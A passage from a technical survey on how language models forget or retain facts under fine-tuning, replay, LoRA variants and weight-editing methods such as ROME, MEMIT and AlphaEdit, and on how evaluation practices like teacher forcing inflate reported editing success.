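In the off-policy version, the teacher generates one answer to each training prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities along that answer. In the on-policy version, the student generates the answer with its current weights, and the teacher provides the probabilities to match at each position. After twenty writes, accuracy on earlier facts was 13% with off-policy distillation. On-policy distillation left it at 27% using the same KL divergence as the off-policy version, and at 31% using reverse KL divergence, which weights disagreements by the student's probabilities instead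 of the teacher's.

So training on the student's own text helped, but all three versions did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on written answers to the same prompts, which scored 46%. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote those answers, and it is a stronger model than the four-billion-parameter teacher, which may explain some of the difference.

### Later facts decide whether earlier ones survive

Varied examples could help in two ways. They might make a fact more resistant to later training, or they might make each round of training less harmful to the facts already stored. To find out which, the researchers fine-tuned the model on one original fact and then on ten later ones, varying the training data for the original and later facts separately. They repeated this for 24 original facts with three random seeds.

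| | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact as a repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact from varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Switching the later facts to varied examples raised accuracy on the original fact by an average of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Making the same switch for the original fact made no clear difference (−2.4 points, interval −9.2 to 4.1). A hospital could therefore train a model on a hundred carefully written records, and the model could still forget them after ten more are added as bare template sentences.

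Some of the benefit may come from smaller weight updates rather than from variety itself. O'Neill and colleagues point out that 24 training steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more than 24 steps spread over varied examples. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Even the better method, fine-tuning on varied examples, did serious damage. After twenty facts, the model's score on a mixed set of 100 mathematics, general knowledge and format-following questions had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%. A hospital's knowledge graph might change by more than twenty facts in a week.

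### Erased or out of reach?

A model can fail every question about a fact and still give the sentence stating it a higher probability than the original model did. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of one such sentence per fact, scaled so that its value was 0 in the original model and 1 just after the write. Suppose writing the Zorvathine fact raises the log-probability of its sentence from −60 to −20. If later writes lower it to −32.4, the sentence has kept 69% of its gain.

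With repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact after the last write in 54 cases (each case is one fact in one of three runs). The median gain that remained was 69%. Of 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact the model had learned later.

This resembles the shared shift towards new answers that Palit and colleagues described. Even when recall was at its worst, their simplified model still ranked the correct answers to most of the hidden facts above the other answers in the same half of the vocabulary. The shift reversed because the model had to tell its new facts apart. A model that trains on one sentence at a time doesn't have to do this, so the shift may not reverse. Varied examples require many different answers about the same fact, which makes it harder for a single answer to dominate. This would explain why the later facts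 matter so much, but nobody has tested it on these models.

The likelihood result is weaker evidence than it first appears because it rests on one sentence per fact, and some of the remaining gain could come from the model getting used to short statements of strange facts in general. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge they did not show that the forgotten facts can be recovered.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct test. As a model learned a second task, its accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that other half recovered, but it should have stayed near zero if the knowledge had been lost. They concluded that most of the knowledge had survived.

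Loss of access is therefore the more likely explanation for the near-total failure after repeated statements. We can conclude much less about varied examples, where the model failed about half the questions but only three cases met the criterion of failing all of them. For someone asking the model a question, the distinction between lost access and erasure matters only if the fact can be recovered.

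### How facts fade with age

The final scores above are averages that combine facts written one step ago with facts written nineteen steps ago. *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates facts by age, the number of updates made since the fact was written. It applies up to 500 updates and tests all the earlier facts after every ten. A fact's half-life is the age at which average accuracy has dropped to half its starting level.

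They tested knowledge editing methods, not fine-tuning, but the results are a reason for caution with both. AlphaEdit, a weight editor designed to avoid changing what the model already stores, was the best at keeping isolated facts. Its half-life depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Half-life (edits) | Average accuracy on past edits | Change when questions are reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 39 | 27.5% | −5.3 points |
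| Llama-3.1 8B | 236 | 73.3% | −16.1 points |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 452 | 88.5% | −55.9 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | over 500 | 97.9% | −93.0 points |

The DeepSeek model seems to forget almost nothing, but it can answer hardly any of the questions once they are reworded. Llama-3's loss is small partly because it had few correct answers to lose. A half-life is also hard to interpret without the starting accuracy. WISE, an editor that stores its changes in a separate copy of some weights, has a half-life of 82 edits on Llama-3.1, but it started with only 2% of the new facts correct.

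Gu and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions about a simulated social network, where the answer depends on several linked facts. Accuracy on these questions sometimes rose with age. The scores are harder to interpret because guessing would give about 25% if every question had four options, as their example does.

### Replay

The oldest remedy for forgetting is to keep training on some old examples along with the new ones, which is called replay. It should work because the loss then includes the old facts, so training can no longer improve the new answers by ruining the old ones. In the earlier two-dimensional example, learning a new fact with key $(0.8, 0.6)$ destroyed the old fact with key $(1, 0)$. Training on both facts leads instead to

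$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1.33 \\ 0 & 1.67 \end{pmatrix},$$

which returns $(1, 0)$ for the old key and $(0, 1)$ for the new one, so both answers are right. This change to the weights has a size of 2.13, compared with 1.28 for the destructive update. Replay can move the weights further and still do less harm, because it moves them in a direction that the old key doesn't use.

The old examples are hard to find because few developers publish the text they trained their models on. Marek and colleagues showed that a model can generate substitute text itself. The training loss also matters. When they replayed text from another model's training data with the ordinary next-token loss, the model forgot more than with no replay, possibly because it was now learning a second new body of text. A KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated forgetting.

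*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) proposes choosing what the old model generates by prompting it with the snippets of the new training text that receive the most attention inside the model. The generated text should then concern subjects close to the new facts, the ones most at risk if interference causes forgetting.

Most tests of replay use whole tasks. *TRACE* (2023) is a benchmark in which a model learns eight tasks in sequence, including specialist knowledge, code and mathematics. It reported that replay gave the best results of the methods it compared, with no overall forgetting. Small amounts of replay do less well. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that replayed 1% of the earlier data still lost 3.4 to 5.4 points on earlier tasks.

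*SEEKR* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) aims to make better use of each old example. It saves copies of the model from earlier tasks and trains the current model to match their outputs and attention weights on the replayed examples. Attention weights determine how much each position draws on the others. Matching every attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) would take a lot of computation, so SEEKR matches only the heads with the highest scores. A head's score is the product of an estimate of how much changing it would hurt the old tasks and a measure of how much it has changed during training so far. The results below are for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on one ordering of the TRACE tasks. The last column compares each earlier task's final score with its score just after the model learned it.

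| Method | Final average score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning in sequence | 47.6 | −11.5 |
| Replay of 1% | 48.5 | −9.7 |
| SEEKR with 1% | 55.0 | −2.6 |
| Replay of 10% | 55.7 | −4.0 |
| SEEKR with 10% | 58.3 | +0.1 |
| Training on all tasks together | 59.4 | – |

SEEKR thus works almost as well with 1% of the old data as plain replay does with 10%. This advantage may not extend to single facts, however. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model learned almost no new facts when only its attention layers could change, so protecting attention patterns may do little to preserve facts stored in the feed-forward layers.

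Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test for knowledge graphs in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They used LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts it didn't know, taken as triples from DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia. The share of facts the model answered less reliably than before was 5.3% after training on one new fact and 24.5% after ten. Adding one known fact for each of the ten new ones reduced the share to 18.1%, and adding one paraphrase of each instead reduced it to 15.4%. With fifty new facts, neither addition made much difference.

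Fifty facts did less damage (14.8%) than ten. Pletenev and colleagues also found that when a few entities dominated the training data, the model tended to fall back on a few overrepresented answers, which again looks like a shared shift. Replay also slowed learning. When each of 3,000 new facts was accompanied by ten known ones, the model learned only 48% of the new facts in ten passes, compared with 98% without the known facts.

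### LoRA and orthogonal updates

LoRA should reduce forgetting because it can change each weight matrix in only a few directions (their number is called the rank). In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), a model trained on programming instructions clearly forgot less with LoRA, scoring 0.509 on tests of its earlier abilities, compared with 0.414 after full fine-tuning. For mathematics, the two methods were almost level. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirms that LoRA usually forgets less, but finds that some choices of learning rate and scaling make it forget more, even at nearly the same accuracy on the new task.

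Long sequences can reverse the advantage altogether. On *TRACE*, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat lost 8.3 points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and 45.7 with LoRA.

Orthogonal LoRA, or O-LoRA, aims at the kind of harmless update that replay found in the two-dimensional example, but without any old data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, give each task its own LoRA addition, freeze the earlier ones, and penalise overlap between the new one and the old ones. In the version that O'Neill and colleagues used, each addition has the form $BA$, where the rows of $A$ are the input directions to which it reacts. The penalty on the $k$th addition is

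$$\lambda \sum_{i<k} \lVert A_i A_k^{\top} \rVert^2,$$

which is zero when the new input directions are at right angles to all the earlier ones. If an old question's vector lies entirely within the old directions, the new addition returns zero for it and the old answer stays the same.

In the original tests of O-LoRA, a T5 model learned fifteen text-classification tasks in sequence. Its average accuracy was 1.6% when it reused a single LoRA addition, 61.2% with a new addition for each task, and 69.6% with the orthogonality penalty as well, so most of the gain came from the new additions. But on SuperNI, a set of more traditional language tasks, He and colleagues found that O-LoRA did worse than plain fine-tuning, with final scores of 30.1 and 26.7 on two task orderings, compared with 42.6 and 50.5.

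For single facts, the penalty made no clear difference. After twenty writes from varied examples, O'Neill and colleagues measured accuracy on application and composition questions at 46.7% with the penalty, 44.4% without it and 45.6% with their usual merged LoRA.

The penalty did reduce the average overlap between additions as intended, from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1. But there was little overlap to remove. Two random sets of 16 directions in a space of 2,500 dimensions, roughly the width of this model, overlap by about 0.006. The additions also represent the old questions poorly. An old question's vector has thousands of components, and most of it can lie outside the 16 directions of its own addition, where a later addition can still act on it.

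### Training only on triples the model lacks

The methods above treat a fact like any other training text. *InfuserKI* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to design a method for knowledge graph triples. It first tests the model on each triple with a multiple-choice question. If the model answers correctly, the triple counts as known and the method doesn't train the model to learn it.

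For the remaining triples, they freeze the original weights and add small trainable networks, called adapters, alongside the feed-forward layers. An adapter that is always active would also change the answers to questions the model already gets right, so each layer has a gate, which InfuserKI calls the infuser. The output of a layer becomes

$$H_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{FFN}(H) + r\,H_{\text{adapter}}, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1,$$

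where a small network calculates $r$ from the average of the incoming vectors $H$. Before the main training, the researchers train this network on a balanced set of known and unknown facts, with a target of 0 for known facts and 1 for unknown ones. If the gate works, the adapter has almost no effect on a question that the model could already answer. A last stage of training teaches the adapters to recognise which relation connects two entities, so that the new facts survive a change of wording.

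In a test on 2,500 triples from UMLS, a large medical knowledge graph, LLaMA-2-7B learned 99% of the unknown facts and kept 99% of the known ones with InfuserKI, compared with 92% and 80% with LoRA. Without InfuserKI's gate, the model kept 92% of the known facts, so the frozen weights and small adapters provide much of the protection and the gate provides the rest. The full method still scored 99% on both measures with 25,000 triples.

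These results are much better than those for the twenty invented facts, but the test was easier because the model learned all the triples in one batch and chose its answers from a list. If updates arrived one after another, the same adapters would have to learn new facts without losing earlier ones, and the gate does not protect newly learned facts from later updates.

Corrections are harder still. The gate relies on a difference between the model's internal state on questions it can answer correctly and on questions it can't. When the model confidently answers "no difference" about FULV and IFL, its internal state may resemble the one it has when it can answer correctly. If the graph now has "inferior", the gate could hold back the adapter on a question where the model needs it.

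## How do editing methods change a single fact, and does the change hold in use?

Fine-tuning changes a model's answer through many small weight updates, whereas weight editing calculates the change directly. The best-known editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), writes one fact by changing one matrix in one layer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, mainly to test a theory about where models store facts.

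### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer that ROME edits. This method corrupts the subject of a sentence and then checks which internal vectors can restore the answer. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a high probability, and the program saves all the internal vectors.
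2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restoration run, the program adds the same noise but puts back one saved vector, at one position and one layer.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third is that vector's indirect effect. Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject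 once its name is complete, and that attention layers later carry the result to the end of the sentence.

### Key, value and update

ROME treats the second matrix of the chosen feed-forward layer as the key-value memory $W$ from the earlier algebra. To find the key $k^*$, it places the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averages the vectors that enter $W$ at the last token of the name.

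To find the value $v^*$, it searches for an output vector that would produce the new answer. It keeps the weights fixed, substitutes a trial vector $z$ for the layer's output at that token, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\log p_z(\text{new answer}) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_z \,\|\, p\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the new answer, averaged over the random texts. The second term compares the model's predictions with and without $z$ on a prompt of the form "FULV is a", so that the model still treats FULV as a chemotherapy regimen.

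The last step changes $W$ so that it returns $v^*$ for $k^*$:

$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}.$$

This formula differs from the earlier one for the smallest change only in the matrix $C$, the uncentred covariance of the keys. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ by averaging $kk^{\top}$ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. The resulting update changes the outputs for the sampled keys the least, in total squared error, of all the changes to $W$ that give exactly $v^*$ at the new key.

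The two-dimensional example shows how much $C$ can help. There, the plain update for the new key $(0.8, 0.6)$ destroyed the old fact with key $(1, 0)$, moving its output from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.36, 0.8)$. Now suppose the stored keys vary a lot in the first coordinate and hardly at all in the second, so that

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k^* = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 60 \end{pmatrix}.$$

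The denominator is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 60 \times 0.6 = 36.64$. For the old key, the product with $C^{-1}k^*$ is $0.8$, so it receives only $0.8/36.64 \approx 0.022$ of the correction $(-0.8, 1)$. It now returns about $(0.98, 0.02)$, and the old answer is safe. The new key returns exactly $(0, 1)$. The edited matrix is

$$W + \Delta \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & -1.31 \\ 0.02 & 1.64 \end{pmatrix},$$

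which is almost the matrix that replay found by training on both facts. ROME gets there without seeing the old fact, because $C$ records which directions the stored keys use.

The covariance $C$ protects other facts only as well as the sample represents their keys. Suppose the sample missed a rare fact with key $(0, 1)$. The plain update would move its output by $(-0.48, 0.6)$, while ROME moves it by $(-1.31, 1.64)$. ROME protects common keys by shifting the change into directions that look unused in the sample, so a fact that depends on those directions is changed more than it would be without $C$. The names of cancer regimens are uncommon in Wikipedia, so a hospital would have reason to estimate $C$ from medical text as well as Wikipedia.

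Another weakness is that the key identifies only the subject. Questions about how FULV compares with IFL and which drugs FULV contains can produce almost the same key at the token "FULV", so the layer returns almost the same new vector for both. Only the KL term protects FULV's other facts, and it covers a single prompt. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited three models with seven to nine billion weights and asked about other relations of the edited subjects. After a ROME edit, the new answer displaced the correct one in 51 to 67% of cases, compared with 2 to 6% in the unedited models.

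ROME edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse need separate edits, so anyone who adds the fact that FULV is inferior to IFL should also add that IFL is superior to FULV.

### MEMIT

ROME writes one fact at a time, but an update to a knowledge graph may contain hundreds. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* extends the method to large batches. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and the columns of $R$ are the errors to correct, MEMIT's update for one layer is

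$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}],$$

where the expectation is again an average over sampled keys and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method protects them. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME and MEMIT pursue the same two goals, to memorise new facts and preserve old ones, but ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error on old and new facts together.

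A MEMIT edit can therefore fall short of its target. In the two-dimensional example with $\lambda = 1$, the new key returns $(0.02, 0.97)$ instead of $(0, 1)$, which makes no practical difference. But with $\lambda$ at about 37, the layer would apply only half the correction, and the new key would return $(0.4, 0.5)$. The best $\lambda$ depends on the length of the keys and the number of new facts. The original experiments typically used a $\lambda$ of 15,000.

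MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, because a large change to one matrix tends to do more damage than smaller changes to several. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. As in ROME, the program first uses gradient descent to find the vector that layer 8 should pass on at the end of the subject's name. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between that vector and the current one, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. After changing each layer, the program recalculates the later ones because their keys have changed.

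The derivation assumes that the trained matrix already stores its old facts with the least possible squared error and that their keys resemble a random sample of inputs. It also requires consistent requests, so a batch can't contain two different objects for the same subject and relation. This is awkward for a knowledge graph, where several such triples can all be true, as when one drug treats several diseases.

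In the original tests, MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, which took more than seven hours on the researchers' unoptimised code. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% after 10,000 successive ROME edits.

### AlphaEdit

MEMIT trades old facts against new ones. AlphaEdit tries to remove the trade-off by allowing changes only in directions that the old keys don't use. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, put the preserved keys into a matrix $K_0$ and look for its null space, which here means the changes $\Delta$ for which $\Delta K_0 = 0$. Adding such a change gives

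$$(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0,$$

so the layer returns exactly what it did before for every preserved key. To confine an edit to this space, the method multiplies it by a projection matrix $P$. The update is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\right)^{-1},$$

where $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits disturb them less, and the identity matrix $I$ limits the size of the change.

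In the two-dimensional example, the old fact uses only the first direction, and $P$ keeps only the second. The smallest change along the second direction that produces the new value gives the same matrix as replay. The $I$ in the formula makes the actual update slightly smaller.

In a real model, hardly any direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 triples drawn at random from Wikipedia and calculate an eigenvalue for each direction, which measures how much the sampled keys use it. They treat directions with eigenvalues up to 0.01 as free, so the null space is approximate. Raising this cut-off leaves more room to write but lets edits disturb more of the sampled facts. If no direction in our example fell below the cut-off, $P$ would be zero and the editor could not write anything.

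Fang and colleagues prove that their projection leaves preserved knowledge intact, but the proof covers only the keys in $K_0$. Their results suggest that these keys leave out a lot of the model's knowledge. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3 8B, the share of questions about similar subjects on which the model preferred the right answer had dropped from 89.5% to 67.9%. With MEMIT, the share was 51.6%, so the projection did help.

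### MEND

MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), uses example edits to train a small second network that turns the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for a new fact into a better update. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has a gradient of 100 million numbers, too many for the second network to handle. But the gradient for one token is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal at its output, so the network needs to process only about 20,000 numbers. It returns two altered vectors, whose product is the change to the weights. During training, one loss rewards the correct answer to a reworded question, and a KL penalty discourages changes to the model's output on a randomly chosen unrelated input. A random input is rarely close to the edited subject, which may be why MEND protects similar subjects poorly. When Meng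 and colleagues trained it on their own set of edits, it learned nearly all the new answers, but the model preferred the right answer for only 5.5% of similar subjects. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the second network is trained for one set of weights and works less well as edits change them. Rewarding reworded questions also doesn't teach the model to use the new fact in reasoning, and *PropMEND* (2025) changes the training losses to address this.

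### Does it matter where the fact is?

ROME and MEMIT are based on the idea that an editing method should locate a fact in the model before changing it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact and edited it with ROME at several layers. If the idea were right, edits should work best at the layers where tracing found the fact.

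Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing located a fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts also appeared to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet editing the usual layers still changed them.

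The percentages overstate the result, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, with GPT-2 XL, and with scores for rewordings and similar subjects. They also tried tasks that should depend more on location, such as erasing a known fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

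Their explanation is that a transformer builds up information across its layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a more specific mechanism. A layer's internal vector varies between subjects along some directions that have no effect on the output. Along other directions it normally doesn't vary, but a change there could alter the answer. A rank-one edit can connect the two, creating a pathway that the model did not use before. The two-dimensional example works in much the same way. Before the edit, the second column of $W$ was zero, so the layer ignored the second input coordinate. ROME put almost the whole change into that column, so the new answer now comes from a coordinate for which the layer had stored nothing.

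Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar result for a general behaviour, truthfulness. In a model with 1,024 attention heads, they compared the 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness with 16 random ones. A simple intervention worked much better at the chosen heads, but with optimised edits, random heads often did just as well. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five matched fine-tuning the whole model. Single facts may behave differently, but the result weakens the argument that a successful edit shows where something is stored.

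Tracing is also sensitive to wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one phrasing, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. These are only a few examples, but a method that edits a single layer needs tracing to identify the same layer however the fact is phrased.

Some evidence does link tracing results to editing success. Meng and colleagues found that, on average, ROME worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, as tracing had suggested. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to identify the right token. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech, edits worked better in layers with stronger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in masked words instead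 of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing effects and editing success were almost perfectly correlated in one model (0.98) but only weakly correlated in the other (0.33), where edits succeeded over a much wider range of layers.

A practical way to choose the layer is to try edits on a sample of facts. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation, based on the gradients of the old and new answers. Some researchers still use tracing. *Moir* (2026) applied it separately to each model to choose MEMIT's layers, and found that the strongest layer in Qwen3 moved from 8 to 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions. So layers chosen by tracing one version of a model can't be assumed to suit the next.

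For a medical correction, the more important consequence is that the old fact may remain in the model. If an edit works by overriding other layers, the weights that produced "no difference" for FULV and IFL could still be intact, and the model could give the old answer to a question that bypasses the edited pathway.

### CounterFact and ZsRE

Most reported success rates come from two sets of tests. ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) consists of questions with real answers. In the version that Meng and colleagues used, each of the 10,000 records has a fact to write into the model, a rewording of that fact, and an unrelated fact that should stay the same. The unrelated facts were a weak test because they covered such a wide range of subjects that every editing method scored between 23% and 25%, about the same as the unedited model.

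Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, which has 21,919 records based on true facts from Wikidata. Each record replaces the true object with a false one, so that the model can't have learned the answer before the edit. It also has two rewordings of the fact and ten questions about similar subjects that share the original object. One such edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After some of the older methods made this edit, the model also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist.

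CounterFact's main scores are lenient because they count an edit as successful whenever the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A model that gives the new answer 3%, the old one 2% and something else 60% would pass, even though it would usually give a different answer. The average gap between the new and old answers' probabilities is more informative. In GPT-2 XL, ROME passed on 96.4% of rewordings with an average gap of 63 percentage points, while MEND passed on 65.4% with an average gap of 12. These scores are mainly of historical interest, since they come from small models and a lenient test.

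### Teacher forcing

Later studies often count correct tokens instead, but usually with teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct preceding tokens. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it, the program attaches the expected answer to the question and runs the model once to get a prediction at every position. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y^*$, the predicted token at position $j$ is

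$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid x,\, y^*_{<j}) \quad \text{with teacher forcing,}$$

$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid x,\, \hat{y}_{<j}) \quad \text{in free generation,}$$

where $<j$ means all earlier positions. In free generation, the model continues from its own words, and one wrong token can change everything after it.

Suppose the correct answer is "fluorouracil plus leucovorin", with each word counted as one token, and the edited model starts with "capecitabine", a different drug. A user would get an answer about capecitabine. Under teacher forcing, however, the test replaces the wrong word with "fluorouracil", and the model then easily predicts "plus" and "leucovorin". It scores two out of three for an answer it would never have given. With a one-word answer such as "inferior", teacher forcing makes much less difference.

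Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such practices inflate the results. They built QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering sets, and edited models on questions the models had answered incorrectly. Each edit started from the original model, so damage from earlier edits could not accumulate. The standard test used teacher forcing and counted matching tokens. In the realistic test, the model received instructions before the question and wrote freely until it stopped, and another language model judged the answer. The results below are for Llama-2-7B-chat.

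| Method | Edited question, standard test | Edited question, realistic test | Rewording, standard test | Rewording, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (a form of fine-tuning) | 100.0% | 61.1% | 96.6% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 74.4% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 79.1% | 45.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 90.0% | 32.8% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 87.7% | 12.2% |
| GRACE (an added memory of edits) | 98.3% | 1.2% | 38.3% | 8.7% |

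The average score on the edited question was about 97% on the standard test and 38.5% on the realistic one. Scores also fell on the old test sets when the researchers changed only how they tested, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop. Across the three models in the study, the average fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. All six methods scored above 90% on the standard test, which hid the differences between them.

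### Which part of the test matters most?

Another factor inflates scores more than teacher forcing does here, although teacher forcing gets most of the blame. Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. Their results can be arranged in steps, each adding one change to the previous test.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
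| Standard | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 90.8% |
| With instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| With free generation | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| With a language model as judge | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| With the model deciding when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

For ROME, replacing teacher forcing with free generation lowers the score by about 8 points, and then letting the model decide when to stop lowers it by about 23 more. Before that second change, the test cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, so anything the model would have generated next is not scored. When allowed to continue, some edited models repeated the right name over and over, and others contradicted themselves, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The size of each drop would differ if the changes were made in another order, because one mistake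 can trigger another.

A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish between a continuation that repeats a name, which is only annoying, and one that adds a false claim, which could mislead a doctor. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) also notes that most editing datasets have answers of fewer than five tokens, while this kind of test lets the model write up to 512. The realistic scores may therefore understate how often the new fact itself is in place, but they are still closer to what a user would experience.

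The older figure of 99.9% reliability that Yao and colleagues reported for fine-tuning on CounterFact also comes from the standard test, which the Mirage study criticises. It doesn't measure the share of users who would have received a correct answer.

The same shortcut can affect the edit itself. Many methods fit the new text by predicting each token from the correct tokens before it. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) finds that when the edit is a passage containing several facts, the beginning of the passage makes the later facts easy to predict, so the loss understates how much the model still has to learn. The edited model then often fails when asked about a later fact without the passage. Using a short sentence for each triple should reduce this problem, but it brings back the lack of variety that made fine-tuning fragile.

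Evaluation has since moved partly to free generation. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes it one of its core measures. *KLOD* (2026) still uses teacher forcing for its main results but adds a check with free generation. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 8B, two competing methods gave the new answer to 53% and 56% of reworded questions, and KLOD did somewhat better. All three did far better than the unedited model, which scored 0.2%, but they still failed on a large share of rewordings.

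### Using the new fact

An edited model can produce the new answer on request without having learned what the sentence means. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested this by editing models with statements of the form "X is Y" or "X is not Y" and then having them complete "X is" or "X is not". The models tended to answer Y in all four combinations. The edit seems to have linked X to Y whether or not the sentence contained "not". This would be a serious fault in medicine, where "not inferior" is a common and important trial result. An edit recording that one regimen is not inferior to another could leave the model answering "inferior".

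Ye and colleagues report more encouraging results. Earlier tests of reasoning with an edited fact usually gave the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", and checked the next tokens with teacher forcing. The model had to combine two facts without writing down the first. Ye and colleagues asked edited chat models such questions in ordinary messages, with no special instructions, and had another language model score from 0 to 100 how well the answers agreed with the new fact.

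Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 after ROME edits and 60.8 after MEMIT edits, up from 6.4 before editing. Of the ROME answers, 57% received full marks and 24% received none. When the edited model answered correctly, it usually reasoned step by step, stating the edited fact and then combining it with knowledge from before the edit. More capable models scored higher, but the comparison included only four models, so other differences between them could be responsible.

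A score of 65.8 on two-step questions looks surprisingly good next to the Mirage study's 58.5% for simply repeating the edited answer, but the studies used different models, questions and scoring, and Ye and colleagues gave partial credit. Newer chat models are also better at reasoning through a question in writing. The low scores from older tests therefore don't show that edited models can't use new facts. Still, a model that fails to use the new fact in about a quarter of cases isn't reliable enough for treatment decisions.

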